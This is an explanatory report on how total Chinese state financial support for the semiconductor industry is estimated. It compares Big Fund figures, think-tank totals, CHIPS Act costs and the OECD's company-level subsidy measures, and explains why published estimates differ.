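# Estimates of total Chinese state financial support for the semiconductor industry

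## How the Chinese state finances chipmakers and how the money can be counted

Phones, cars and data centres run on semiconductors, or chips, and a single advanced chip factory can cost 10 billion dollars or more. The Chinese state has backed the industry since the 1950s, when a state laboratory made the country's first transistor. The current effort dates from 2014, and *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019) described its plans as China's most ambitious and best funded up to that point. China publishes no total for its support, and outside estimates range from under 2 billion dollars of disclosed grants in one year to several hundred billion dollars over a decade. Both figures can be right because they count different things over different periods.

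The total is missing partly because no single body pays. Beijing sets the direction, but provinces, cities, state banks and state-owned firms provide much of the money from their own accounts. The five-year plan for electronics manufacturing that Beijing released in September 2026, for example, puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). The funders don't obviously coordinate. Arrian Ebrahimi, a law student who published a count of state money in chip-equipment firms in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025, checked what state-owned investors did after the central government changed its stake in AMEC, a leading equipment maker. They all bought or all sold in only four of 11 three-month periods. Evidence from one company is thin, but it fits a system in which many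 bodies spend separately and nobody adds up the total.

These bodies also publish little. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that collects economic data, says in *Government support in industrial sectors* (2023) that most governments do not disclose which agencies give support, in what form, to whom and how much. More than seven years after China launched Made in China 2025, its best-known industrial programme, the OECD still could not tell how much public money was going into it. Researchers can add up announced programmes, but Ebrahimi thinks this method cannot give even a rough figure for money actually spent. They can instead start from the firms that receive the money. Listed companies have to explain their income to investors and risk legal penalties if they hide it. But unlisted companies, which include some of China's most important chip firms, mostly publish nothing.

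### The channels

Government support here means any financial benefit a firm gets from a state body. Chipmakers in China get it mainly in four ways.

Grants are the simplest form of support, cash that the firm never repays. Officials award them case by case, and one company may receive them from many government offices. Naura, a large equipment maker, received 121.7 million yuan in grants in 2022, of which 30.2 million came from a single Beijing municipal programme.

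Tax concessions are harder to measure because analysts have to decide what normal taxation would have been. China's standard corporate income tax rate is 25%. A firm that owes 250 million yuan at that rate but pays 150 million appears to have received 100 million yuan in support. The OECD warns against counting every such gap as support, because firms everywhere may deduct past losses from present profits. A factory that has no taxable profit yet also gains nothing from an income-tax break.

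Chipmakers also borrow, usually from state banks, at lower interest rates than their credit risk would warrant. Only the interest saved counts as support. To measure this support, the OECD estimates the rate a private lender would have charged. It starts from a risk-free rate, adds a margin for the borrower's credit risk, and adds a further margin where a government guarantee has made the borrower look safer than it is. When the loan terms are secret, each step involves guesswork.

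Equity is the hardest kind of state financing to count. When a state fund buys shares in a chipmaker, the firm gets cash and the state gets an asset. The purchase is support only if the shares earn less than the required return, which is the yearly return a private investor would demand for the same risk. The shortfall is called below-market equity.

The buyers include provincial investors and state-owned companies. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* reports that when the memory-chip maker YMTC registered a $2.9 billion project in September 2025, investors owned by Hubei province backed it and the national chip fund did not. In July 2026 the state insurer China Life announced a chip fund of 5 billion yuan ($737 million). *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds* (Feng, 2026) describes it as one of several new funds from state and provincial companies.

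### The Big Fund

The best-known buyer is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which the state has set up in three phases. The yuan figures below are registered capital, as reported in The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024). The dollar figures for the first two phases come from Capital Brief's *China unveils US$47.5b fund to boost semiconductor sector* and use roughly the 2024 exchange rate.

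| Phase | Set up | Registered capital | In dollars | Finance ministry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | 19.2 billion | 36.5% |
| Two | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | 28.2 billion | 11.0% |
| Three | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | 47.5 billion | 17.4% |

The fund's three phases total about 687 billion yuan, or 95 billion dollars. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in every phase, but its stakes add up to only about a fifth of the money. Phase three has 19 shareholders. TechNode (2024) lists one of them, China Development Bank Capital, an arm of the state's main policy bank, with 10.5%. Six big state-owned commercial banks pledged 114 billion yuan to phase three, a third of that phase's capital, as Liu and Ma (2024) reported in *Six banks to invest in big way in IC fund*.

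The fund's capital has been pledged but may not all have been paid in. Bank of China's *Announcement on External Investment* says only that the bank "proposes to invest" 21.5 billion yuan. According to Caixin Global (2024), China Construction Bank promised the same sum and said it would finish paying within ten years of the fund's registration, which gives it until 2034. The Star reported that the finance ministry has "paid-in capital" of 60 billion yuan, but this is exactly the ministry's 17.4% share of the whole fund, so it may be the amount the ministry committed rather than the amount it has paid.

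Investing the money also takes time. By March 2022, when phase two was about two and a half years old, it had announced investments of 79 billion yuan, or 39% of its capital, in 38 companies.

Phase three began with an investment of 160 billion yuan (21.9 billion dollars), according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund Phase 3*. In January 2025 it launched a 60 billion yuan fund for artificial intelligence. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reported that by October 2026 this fund had started to back developers of AI models, so some money that appears to support chips is going to AI developers instead. During 2025 phase three also bought stakes in makers of chip equipment and materials, and by November 2026, DIGITIMES reported, it was turning to large factories and acquisitions of equipment firms. None of these reports gives the total phase three has paid out.

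One of the factories is in Wuxi and belongs to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026), an article in the business daily 每日经济新闻, reports from company records that the factory company's registered capital rose from 6.68 million dollars to 4.17 billion in autumn 2026. A subsidiary fund of phase three took 15%, or about 625 million dollars of registered capital. A China Development Bank financing vehicle took 14%, a Wuxi investment company took 20%, and Hua Hong companies hold the rest. Some of the subsidiary fund's money may have started in a state bank and passed through phase three before reaching the factory. Adding up the bank's pledge, the fund's capital and the factory's new shares would then count the same money three times.

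Some deals bring a chipmaker no new state cash. In June 2026 the Big Fund became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, through a transaction worth 40.6 billion yuan (6 billion dollars). Cao (2026) explains in *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* that SMIC issued new shares to five part-owners of a Beijing subsidiary, including the Big Fund, in exchange for their 49% of the subsidiary. The Big Fund swapped one holding for another, but a tally of headline deal values would still count billions of yuan.

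The size of a fund is an announced total, whether or not the money has been paid out. Money that reaches a firm can be counted in two ways. The gross amount is the full grant, loan or share purchase, with nothing deducted for what the state may get back. The subsidy equivalent is only the part that a private lender or investor would not have given. The two amounts are the same for a grant but can differ greatly for equity.

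### The relative size of the channels

Ebrahimi's count is useful because it allows grants and tax credits to be compared with state equity among firms that make chipmaking equipment.

| Year | Grants and tax credits | State equity purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.87 billion dollars | 3.26 billion dollars |
| 2022 | 0.28 billion dollars | 0.89 billion dollars |
| 2023 | 0.50 billion dollars | 1.78 billion dollars |

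Equity is more than three times as large in every year. The Big Fund supplied 0.65 billion of the 3.26 billion dollars in 2021, and state-owned enterprises, including state banks, supplied the other 2.61 billion. An estimate that counted only the Big Fund would have missed four-fifths of the state's share purchases.

For listed firms, Ebrahimi tracked quarterly changes in the holdings of each firm's ten largest shareholders and compared them with the new shares the firm issued, since only new shares bring a company cash. For unlisted firms, he relied on press reports of funding rounds. He calculated tax credits as the difference between the tax a firm owed by statute and the tax it paid.

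Ebrahimi had to make a stronger assumption to estimate the unlisted firms' grants and taxes. He looked for one published number per firm, such as revenue or operating profit, and assumed that the firm's other figures stood in the same proportion to it as at the average listed firm. For example, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's only maker of lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon), reportedly had an operating profit of 1.2 billion yuan in 2022. He multiplied that by the listed firms' ratio of tax owed to operating profit, and estimated the company's other figures in a similar way. The method gave some firms negative tax credits. He concedes that it fails for individual companies but argues that it works in aggregate. That holds only if unlisted firms resemble listed ones on average, which is doubtful for grants, because officials award them case by case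 and may well favour a strategic firm that has yet to go public.

"More than three times" is only a rough indication, because the equity figures cover 22 firms and the subsidy figures cover 11, with only partial overlap. The equity figures also count the full amount invested, only part of which may be a benefit to the firm, whereas the full value of a grant or tax credit is a benefit.

A narrower count includes only government grants but covers many more firms. About 190 listed chip companies disclosed 12.1 billion yuan (1.75 billion dollars) of grants for 2022, or around 64 million yuan per company. Tom's Hardware took this figure from DIGITIMES, which took it from the *South China Morning Post*. It excludes cheap loans, state equity and all unlisted firms. Phase three of the Big Fund is nominally 28 times as large, but the two amounts are hardly comparable because the grants are cash received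 in one year, while the fund's total is share purchases promised over a decade.

### What counts as a subsidy in trade law

The word "subsidy" also has a legal meaning, and much of the dispute over Chinese chips is about that meaning. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies, a measure is a subsidy if a government or "public body" makes a financial contribution that confers a benefit. The contribution can be a grant, a loan, a purchase of shares or tax that the state chooses not to collect. It confers a benefit if the firm gets better terms than the market would offer. Other countries can act against a subsidy only if it is specific to certain firms or industries.

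A cash grant to a chip factory easily qualifies as a subsidy under WTO rules. Money from state banks and funds is harder to classify, first because it is disputed whether they are public bodies. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2011 that state ownership is not enough to make an entity a public body and that the entity must hold or exercise governmental authority. In the same case, it let stand a US finding that China's state-owned commercial banks met this standard. The United States has objected to the standard ever since because it wants government control to be enough.

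The Chinese institutions' own statements support viewing the money both as commercial investment and as state support. The six banks in phase three said that they would use their own resources and that the investment suited their business strategies, which suggests a commercial motive, but they also said that it followed national policy. China Life was more direct, calling itself "a significant force of state-owned capital" with a responsibility to support national strategies.

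Whether state investment confers a benefit is just as contested. If private investors buy the same shares at the same price, it is hard to argue that the state overpaid. In 2021, private investors put about 3 billion dollars into the equipment firms Ebrahimi studied, nearly as much as the state. They may have invested because the state was there to absorb losses, but nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise. Specificity is easier to show, at least for the Big Fund, which exists to invest in one industry, though a tax break open to high-tech firms of every kind is harder to call specific.

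The OECD defines government support more broadly than existing trade rules do, and holds that those rules do not fully capture support that passes through firms in which governments have a stake. Economists can therefore count a payment as support even if it does not meet the legal test for a subsidy.

### One factory, several totals

A hypothetical example shows how much the estimate of state support depends on the counting method. A new factory gets a grant of 1 billion yuan. A state bank lends it 5 billion yuan at 3% interest, when the market rate would be 5%. State funds buy 10 billion yuan of its shares, which earn 4% a year, while a private investor would require 10%.

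| Billion yuan | Gross amount | Subsidy equivalent, first year | Subsidy equivalent, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loan | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Equity | 10.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Total | 16.0 | 1.7 | 4.5 |

The loan row multiplies the two-point interest gap by 5 billion yuan, and the equity row multiplies the six-point shortfall by 10 billion yuan. The five-year column assumes that the grant is made only once, that the loan and the shares stay in place on the same terms, and that a yuan in year five is worth the same as a yuan today.

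A newspaper could truthfully report that the state put 16 billion yuan into this factory. An economist would put the first-year subsidy at 1.7 billion yuan if they count low returns on state shares as a subsidy, and at 1.1 billion if they don't. Counting them brings the five-year subsidy to 4.5 billion yuan. Two-thirds of that is the equity shortfall, the only item that appears in nobody's accounts. The shortfall depends on the required return, which is a judgement. Lowering it from 10% to 7% reduces the five-year total to 3 billion yuan.

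Ebrahimi's figures for 2021 include 3.26 billion dollars of state equity and 0.87 billion of grants and tax credits. If the return on the equity had fallen short by six percentage points a year, as in the example, the equity would have provided about 0.2 billion dollars of support in the first year, well below the grants and tax credits. The state would have to hold the shares for more than four years before the total shortfall matched the 0.87 billion.

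## The case that China has far outspent the United States

A bar chart in Kennedy (2026), *The Power of Innovation*, puts spending on chip policy in 2014–2023 at $142 billion in China and $39 billion in the United States. Kennedy works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Tom's Hardware used the ratio in its headline, *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*.

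There are decent reasons to think that the ratio of 3.6 is too low. China launched the Big Fund in 2014, eight years before Congress passed the CHIPS Act, and its provinces and cities have been setting up chip funds since 2015. The $142 billion covers only these investment funds, not cash grants, tax breaks, cheap loans, or the land and utilities that local governments provide to chip factories below cost. The American $39 billion is what Congress set aside for factories, and companies had received almost none of it by the end of 2023. Counting only money paid by then would lower the Chinese figure too, but the American figure would fall to nearly zero, so the ratio would be higher.

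Despite the spending, Kennedy calls China's drive for advanced chips a "disruptive failure" and points out that Chinese companies account for 4.5% of world chip shipments, against about 50% for American ones. The claim that China spent far more than the United States depends heavily on the 142 billion figure.

### The parts of the 142 billion

Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024) first published the figure in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a report for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body that lobbies Congress for the American chip industry. Their chart labels the 142 billion "equity funds" but doesn't give a period or show the calculation. However, an appendix lists the sizes of the funds, which add up to exactly 142 billion.

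| Fund | Billion dollars | Status in the 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund phase one | 20 | Raised |
| Big Fund phase two | 32 | Raised |
| Big Fund phase three | 40 | Planned |
| At least 15 provincial and city funds | 50 | Raised |
| Total | 142 | |

So the 142 billion is an announced total, including 40 billion that the state had yet to raise. Kennedy writes that the Big Fund alone "invested over $140 billion", but his source lists only 92 billion for the Big Fund, including planned money.

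The dates don't fit either, because China set up phase three in May 2024, after Kennedy's period ends. Without it, the Chinese total is 102 billion and the ratio falls to 2.6. Tom's Hardware wrongly said that the 142 billion excludes phase three. Adding the fund's 47.5 billion on that basis gives 189.5 billion, nearly five times the American figure, but counts 40 billion twice. The correct adjustment is to replace the planned 40 billion with the registered 47.5 billion, which adds 7.5 billion. BCG and SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a briefing deck dated June, still used 142 billion after phase three had launched at the higher sum.

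The chip lobby has an interest in a high estimate of Chinese support. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that Congress consider making the American chip tax credit permanent and extending it to chip design. That interest isn't evidence that their estimate is wrong, and their figures for the first two phases are close to the registered capital. Their figure for the local funds is less reliable. SIA's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021) put the combined size of more than 15 local funds at 25 billion dollars. Three years later, Varadarajan and colleagues put "at least 15" at 50 billion, without explaining the increase. With the older figure, the total would be 117 billion.

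In July 2021 SIA put the Big Fund's actual investments at 39 billion dollars, which happens to equal the sum Congress later set aside for factories. That figure looks a little high, because all of phase one's capital plus the investments that phase two had announced by March 2022 comes to about 218 billion yuan, or 34 billion dollars at the exchange rate of the time. The fund may have sold some early holdings and reinvested the proceeds, which would explain the gap, but then the 39 billion includes some of the state's money twice.

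### The 150 and 322 billion totals

SIA's 2021 paper also has a total of its own, "well over $150 billion from 2014 through 2030". It is close to 142 billion, but only because two different lists happen to reach similar sums. SIA counted less for funds and added other kinds of support:

- 56 billion for the first two phases of the Big Fund
- 25 billion for local funds
- more than 50 billion for grants, equity investments and low-interest loans
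- a corporate tax exemption that "could be valued at over $20 billion"

These items add up to 151 billion. They may overlap, since SIA doesn't say whether the "equity investments" in the third item include purchases by the funds in the first two. (SIA's own subtotal for the funds is 73 billion, although its figures add up to 81.) The loans are probably gross amounts, and less than half of the period had passed when SIA wrote.

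The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (2023) gives a much larger total, putting China's "government outlays" on chips at "an estimated $322 billion to date". A footnote breaks this into $150 billion that China planned to channel through its first national fund, $29 billion for the second fund, and $143 billion for a package that the press reported in December 2022.

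The last item should not be included. *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms* (Zhu 2022), a Reuters report, cites three unnamed sources who described a plan to spend more than 1 trillion yuan over five years. No money had been spent. The Congressional Research Service notes, 17 pages after its total, that the plan might be on hold, but adds that new funds may already have been paying for imported equipment.

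The plan's arithmetic is also odd. According to Zhu, most of the money would fund a 20% subsidy for Chinese firms that bought Chinese-made equipment. To use even half of the $143 billion this way, firms would have to buy about $358 billion of equipment in five years, or more than $70 billion a year. SIA had expected the Chinese chip industry's total capital spending in 2022 to be $15.3 billion. Unless Beijing expected a nearly fivefold jump, either the total or the description of how it would be spent must be wrong.

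Without the package, $179 billion remains. The second fund's $29 billion is probably double-counted. In January 2022, more than two years after China announced that fund, the Congressional Research Service (2022) still put outlays at "$150 billion to date". Either the $150 billion already covered the second fund or the service had not updated its figure. The $150 billion was an ambition for state financing, and phase one's registered capital was only about a seventh of it. The footnote doesn't establish that state financing had reached $150 billion by 2023, though it may well have done so through all channels combined.

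The press has repeatedly reported large packages before anyone could confirm them. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were considering a further 200 to 500 billion yuan (28 to 70 billion dollars) of chip incentives. This was also a proposal, and adding it to money already spent would repeat the mistake in the 322 billion figure.

CSIS's *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022) estimated that China spent at least 1.73% of its GDP, or about $248 billion, on industrial policy in 2019. This figure is easy to mistake for a chip total, but it covers all industries in a single year. It combines channels such as direct subsidies, tax incentives, cheap credit and state investment funds, and isn't broken down by industry, so it can't be used to confirm or refute any of the chip figures.

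### What the CHIPS Act costs

The American figure of 39 billion dollars also covers only part of the available support. In the CHIPS Act, Congress appropriated 52.7 billion dollars for fiscal years 2022 to 2027, with 39 billion for factories, 13.2 billion for research and workforce programmes, and 0.5 billion for an international supply chain fund. The factory money includes 2 billion for older types of chip and 3.5 billion for a secure defence programme.

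The Commerce Department may use up to $6 billion of the $39 billion to cover the cost of loans and loan guarantees with a face value of up to $75 billion. A gross count of American support could therefore include $75 billion of lending, while a count of subsidy equivalents would include at most $6 billion, which is already part of the $39 billion.

The department had signed awards of about 33 billion dollars by January 2025, but it pays in stages as companies meet construction and production milestones. Intel, the largest recipient, was awarded up to 7.9 billion and had received 2.2 billion of it by August 2025. The government then agreed to turn the remaining 5.7 billion, and another 3.2 billion from the secure defence programme, into Intel shares. This gave it a stake of about 10% at below the market price.

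The Intel deal leaves the gross amount of American support unchanged but lowers the subsidy equivalent. Intel had expected to keep 8.9 billion dollars without giving anything in return, but instead gave up shares worth more than that, so the deal's subsidy equivalent is close to zero. But if China's purchases of shares in chip companies are counted in full, the Intel purchase must be too.

The biggest omission from the chart's American bar is the investment tax credit, which Varadarajan and colleagues list but give no value. They count tax relief for other places, including 55 billion dollars for South Korea and 16 billion for Taiwan, so the American figure is low even by the chart's own standard.

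The credit pays back 35% of what a company spends on building and equipping a chip factory. In 2025, Congress raised the rate from 25% for property that enters use from 2026 on. According to SEMI (2026), a trade body for the chip supply chain, the credit is refundable, so a company with no tax bill gets the money in cash. China's income-tax exemptions don't provide cash to companies that owe no tax.

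Official estimates of the credit's cost are modest, totaling $32.6 billion. The estimate was $24 billion when Congress passed the act. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, put the cost of raising the rate at $8.6 billion over 2025–2034. The committee may have been assessing an earlier draft with a smaller increase, in which case the real cost is higher.

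The 24 billion dollar estimate for the tax credit is probably far too low. At the original 25% rate, it implies only 96 billion dollars of qualifying investment. Varadarajan and colleagues expect private companies to invest 2.3 trillion dollars in chip factories worldwide in 2024–2032, including 28%, or about 645 billion, in the United States. If half of that US investment qualified at 35%, the credit would cost about 113 billion, almost three times the factory grants. The share that will qualify is uncertain because companies must start construction by 31 December 2026. But the credit has no overall cap, so its cost rises with qualifying investment.

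According to 박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill on 19 November 2026 to extend the CHIPS Act tax credit by five years. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, argues for letting the credit expire because it subsidises data centres and the AI buildout. Intel's former chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, wants it to run until 2032. 박 reports that Gelsinger supported his case by comparing the 47.5 billion dollars of Big Fund phase three with the 39 billion of CHIPS Act factory grants. The comparison leaves out the tax credit itself, which Gelsinger called the act's most effective provision.

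China has also complained about American support. In January 2025 its commerce ministry said it would look into Chinese chipmakers' claims that subsidies let American firms sell older types of chip in China at unfairly low prices. The formal case it opened that September was about dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or for less than at home. A dumping case compares prices and doesn't require adding up subsidies, so this one was unlikely to produce a Chinese estimate of American spending. In November 2025 the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce.

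### Recomputing the ratio

The table starts from Kennedy's chart and makes one change at a time. Each row keeps the changes above it. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Change | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's chart | 142 | 39 | 3.6 |
| Use phase three's registered capital | 149.5 | 39 | 3.8 |
| Add the US tax credit at official estimates | 149.5 | 71.6 | 2.1 |
| Add US research and workforce money | 149.5 | 84.8 | 1.8 |
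| Add SIA's figures for Chinese tax breaks, grants, loans and other equity | 219.5 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Assume that the US tax credit costs 113 billion | 219.5 | 165.2 | 1.3 |

Correcting phase three barely changes the comparison, but including the tax credit changes it a great deal, and the credit's cost is the least certain number on the American side. Stopping at 1.8 would be unfair because that figure counts tax relief only on the American side. The 70 billion that SIA's figures add to China's side is rough, though. It may count some equity twice, probably includes loans in full, and dates from 2021. China also funds chip research, which has no separate row.

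The table leaves out aid from American states because there is no reliable total. Varadarajan and colleagues list programmes in Texas, Oregon, Arizona and Colorado with one-off budgets totalling about 1.7 billion dollars. New York offers up to 10 billion dollars over many years. Adding all of this would lower the 1.8 in the table to about 1.5, but it would mix budgets with offers that companies may never take up. The table also leaves out the cheap land and utilities that Chinese cities provide, which could easily be worth more than the American state aid.

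The last row also covers a longer period, comparing Chinese funds, some of which will still be paying out in the 2030s, with American tax credits on factories that companies will build as late as 2032. China was almost certainly far ahead in money paid by the end of 2023, since it had been investing for nine years and the United States had barely begun. It probably still leads when commitments up to the early 2030s are counted, but the lead could be small.

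All of these ratios count share purchases as if they were grants, and dropping that assumption changes the result as much as anything in the table. Varadarajan and colleagues report that Chinese funds have already raised 102 billion dollars. If the funds invested all of it, held the shares for five years on average, and earned six percentage points a year less than the required return, as in the earlier factory example, the subsidy equivalent would be about 31 billion dollars. American factory grants total about 30 billion dollars excluding the Intel conversion, so the two countries' support would be about equal on these two items alone. But the six points are an assumption, and at twelve points China's support would be about double the American figure.

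## The case that Chinese chipmakers get the most support relative to their sales

A government can spend less in total than its rivals and still give its companies more support for their size. The OECD measures this by dividing the support a company receives in a year by its revenue. Chinese chipmakers rank first on this measure. The OECD reports that subsidies to the large ones reached nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022, while the average for chipmakers worldwide is just over 2%. The evidence for the ranking is strong, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

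### Why the OECD starts from the companies

Kennedy's ratio of 3.6 compares sums that governments and funds set aside, which are a poor guide to how much any company received. The OECD instead starts from company accounts, which show the money that reached them. The accounts include grants from cities as well as ministries, and they help analysts detect cheap loans from state banks, which may not appear in any government budget.

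Relying on published programmes also makes governments that disclose more appear to spend more. According to the OECD's *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (2025), studies that count published measures find more industrial policy in advanced economies than in China. These counts give small and large measures equal weight, and one government may publish every grant separately while another publishes a single programme. For China, they mostly pick up the grants that listed companies report.

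The OECD's company-level method can be used to compare companies, but not to produce a national total for China. It can cover only large firms with usable accounts, and the OECD usually can't tell which policy a payment served. The OECD also has no estimate of the value of cheap land, and its energy estimates cover too few firms to include in its main database.

### The 2019 study

The OECD first applied this method to chips in 2019, in *Measuring distortions in international markets*. It found that 21 large firms, which earned about two-thirds of the world's chip revenue in 2018, received more than $50 billion of support over 2014–2018.

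*China's semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective* (Sauvage and Steidl, 2022) lists four Chinese firms among the 21: the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the packaging and testing firm JCET, and Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group controlled by a state university. The 50 billion dollars therefore includes support for non-Chinese firms, and about a third of it went to three of them, Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

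The ranking changes when the OECD divides support by revenue, with the five largest recipients being SMIC, Tsinghua Unigroup, Hua Hong, JCET and the European firm STMicroelectronics. TechNode (2019) reported that SMIC's support exceeded 40% of its revenue. The OECD's summary gives no figure for SMIC, but the claim is plausible because below-market equity alone exceeded 30% of revenue at two firms in the sample.

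The equity estimate is the most contested part of the study. The OECD estimated the equity support at $5 billion to $15 billion for the six firms in which governments held stakes, and attributed 86% of it to China, or $4.3 billion to $12.9 billion. TechNode says Chinese firms "received" the 86%, while the OECD says China "provided" it, but this makes little difference here because Chinese state investors mostly hold shares in Chinese firms. China also accounted for 98% of the below-market debt.

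According to Sauvage and Steidl of the OECD, cheap loans and equity made up about a third of the $50 billion in total support, or around $17 billion. Roughly $15 billion of that would have come from China. The rest of the total was mainly research support and investment incentives, which many governments offer.

### From company accounts to a subsidy figure

The OECD takes grants and tax concessions from company accounts and compares loan rates with what a private lender would charge. For equity, it estimates the required return and multiplies any shortfall in the actual return by the equity the state holds.

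The loan comparison shows a lot of support in China because state banks lend to many companies at close to the official benchmark rate, whatever their credit risk. The OECD found that many corporate loans there had rates even below the one-year benchmark.

To estimate the required return, the OECD uses the capital asset pricing model, a standard formula in finance:

required return = risk-free rate + beta × market premium

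The risk-free rate is what a safe government bond pays. The market premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general. Beta measures how strongly one company's shares move with the market. If beta is 1.4, the shares tend to rise or fall 14% when the market moves 10%. If the risk-free rate is 3% and the market premium is 5%, a chipmaker with a beta of 1.4 has a required return of 3% + 1.4 × 5%, or 10%. If it earns 6% and the state holds 1 billion dollars of its equity, the shortfall is four percentage points and the year's support is 40 million dollars.

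Lowering beta to 1.0 reduces the required return to 8% and halves the support to 20 million dollars. An unlisted company has no share price from which to calculate beta, so analysts have to use the betas of similar listed firms.

In a later study of 306 manufacturers covering 2005–2019, the OECD checked its results against a second benchmark, the average return in each industry. Among companies in which governments held more than 25% of the shares, it found that almost all the chipmakers had returns below both benchmarks. One badly chosen beta is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole result, though both comparisons use the same profit data.

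### Objections to the equity estimate

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, call the OECD's 2019 study "excellent" but dispute its treatment of equity. They argue that the large figures for Chinese firms depend on that treatment.

A chip factory costs a great deal before it earns anything, so a test of each year's profits can make a slow investment look subsidised. For example, a state fund with a required return of 10% might invest 100 in a company that earns nothing for three years and then 15 a year indefinitely. The test would show a subsidy in the first three years, even though the later profits are enough to meet the required return.

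| | Each of years 1–3 | Each year from year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0 | 15 |
| Required profit | 10 | 10 |
| Difference | −10 | +5 |

The yearly test records 30 of support in the first three years, even though a private investor would have been happy to make the same investment. At a 10% return, 15 a year forever is worth 150 at the end of year three, just before the first profitable year. Discounted by three years, that is worth about 113 today. Subtracting the 100 invested leaves a net present value of about 13, so the state has provided no subsidy.

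A yearly test would give the same answer if it ran long enough and subtracted the later surpluses. In today's money, the three shortfalls are worth about 25 and the surpluses about 38, which again leaves 13. It's unclear from the OECD's summary whether the 2019 totals subtract surpluses. In its later study, the OECD averaged each company's returns over several years, so good years could offset bad ones. Goldberg and colleagues describe the 2019 test as a separate judgement on each year, which suggests that surpluses weren't subtracted. Even if they were, a five-year study would count three shortfalls of 10 and only two surpluses of 5, and so record 20 of support that doesn't exist.

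The example makes the state's investment look too good, though, because real chip factories don't earn profits forever. If the investment paid out 15 a year for only ten years and was then worthless, its net present value would be about minus 31, and the yearly test's figure of 30 would be about right. The OECD also tests whole companies, whose older factories may be profitable while new ones are not. Sauvage and Steidl describe below-market equity as equity that earns returns "consistently" below what private investors would demand. Five years is a short time to establish that for a company that keeps building factories.

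Goldberg and colleagues also object to testing companies one at a time. The Big Fund holds many companies, and such an investor may expect a few big successes to pay for the failures. Suppose a fund puts 100 into each of ten companies. Nine earn 5 a year and the tenth earns 60. The fund earns 105 on 1,000, slightly above a required return of 10%. But testing each company separately would count 45 of support, because each of the nine weak companies earns 5 less than required.

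This objection is sound in principle, but it depends on some companies having succeeded. The OECD studied large companies, among which one would expect to find many of the successes, and almost all the state-backed chip companies in its later study underperformed. The successes could still be among smaller designers or equipment makers. A fund can also profit by selling shares for more than it paid, which a test based on company profits may miss.

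Goldberg and colleagues question the OECD's benchmark, which assumes that a market return exists for every chip company, whatever market it operates in. Some worthwhile activities might never attract private money. A lack of private investors may justify state investment, but it doesn't make the support smaller. If no private investor would have bought the shares on any terms, the OECD's reasoning allows the whole purchase to count as support.

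Their remaining objection implies that the OECD's estimates are too low. Researchers learn most from the accounts of large, successful firms, so the method misses government money spent on companies that failed or stayed small, and on many unlisted ones. The 2019 study left out Huawei's chip designer HiSilicon, which was the only Chinese company among the world's 20 largest chip firms by revenue in 2018, according to TechNode. Other countries have failed and unlisted chip firms too, so including them all would raise the totals without necessarily changing the ranking.

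### What the MAGIC database adds

The OECD has since extended its method to other industries in the MAGIC database. The first version covered 482 manufacturers, 132 of them Chinese, in 14 industries from 2005 to 2022. The June 2026 version covers 525 manufacturers in 15 industries up to 2024, according to the OECD's *MAGIC database of industrial subsidies*.

The OECD's *Industrial subsidies reach highest levels since the global financial crisis* (2026) reports that subsidies across all 15 industries came to 108 billion dollars in 2024, or 1.3% of the companies' revenue. Large Chinese companies averaged 3.1%, according to *OECD reports Chinese firms enjoy far more industrial subsidies* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. In chips, the OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* found that support relative to revenue had risen considerably since at least 2020. It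 rose in most regions, but Chinese firms still received the most for their size.

MAGIC counts grants, tax concessions and cheap loans, but not below-market equity, which the OECD is still working to add. This makes it a useful check on the 2019 study.

| | 2019 study | MAGIC, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 21 chip firms | 525 firms in 15 industries |
| Period | 2014–2018 | 2005–2024 |
| Below-market equity | Included | Left out |
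| Chinese result in chips | SMIC above 40% of revenue | China-based firms near 10% in 2021 and 2022 |

Chinese chipmakers still get the most support relative to their sales when the OECD leaves out the disputed equity estimates, at least in the early 2020s, so those estimates did not create China's lead. Adding equity would probably widen it. However, the MAGIC data can't confirm that China accounted for 86% of below-market equity or that SMIC's support ever exceeded 40% of revenue. The difference between the 40% and 10% figures also doesn't show that support fell, because the first is for SMIC alone and includes equity, while the second is an average that excludes it.

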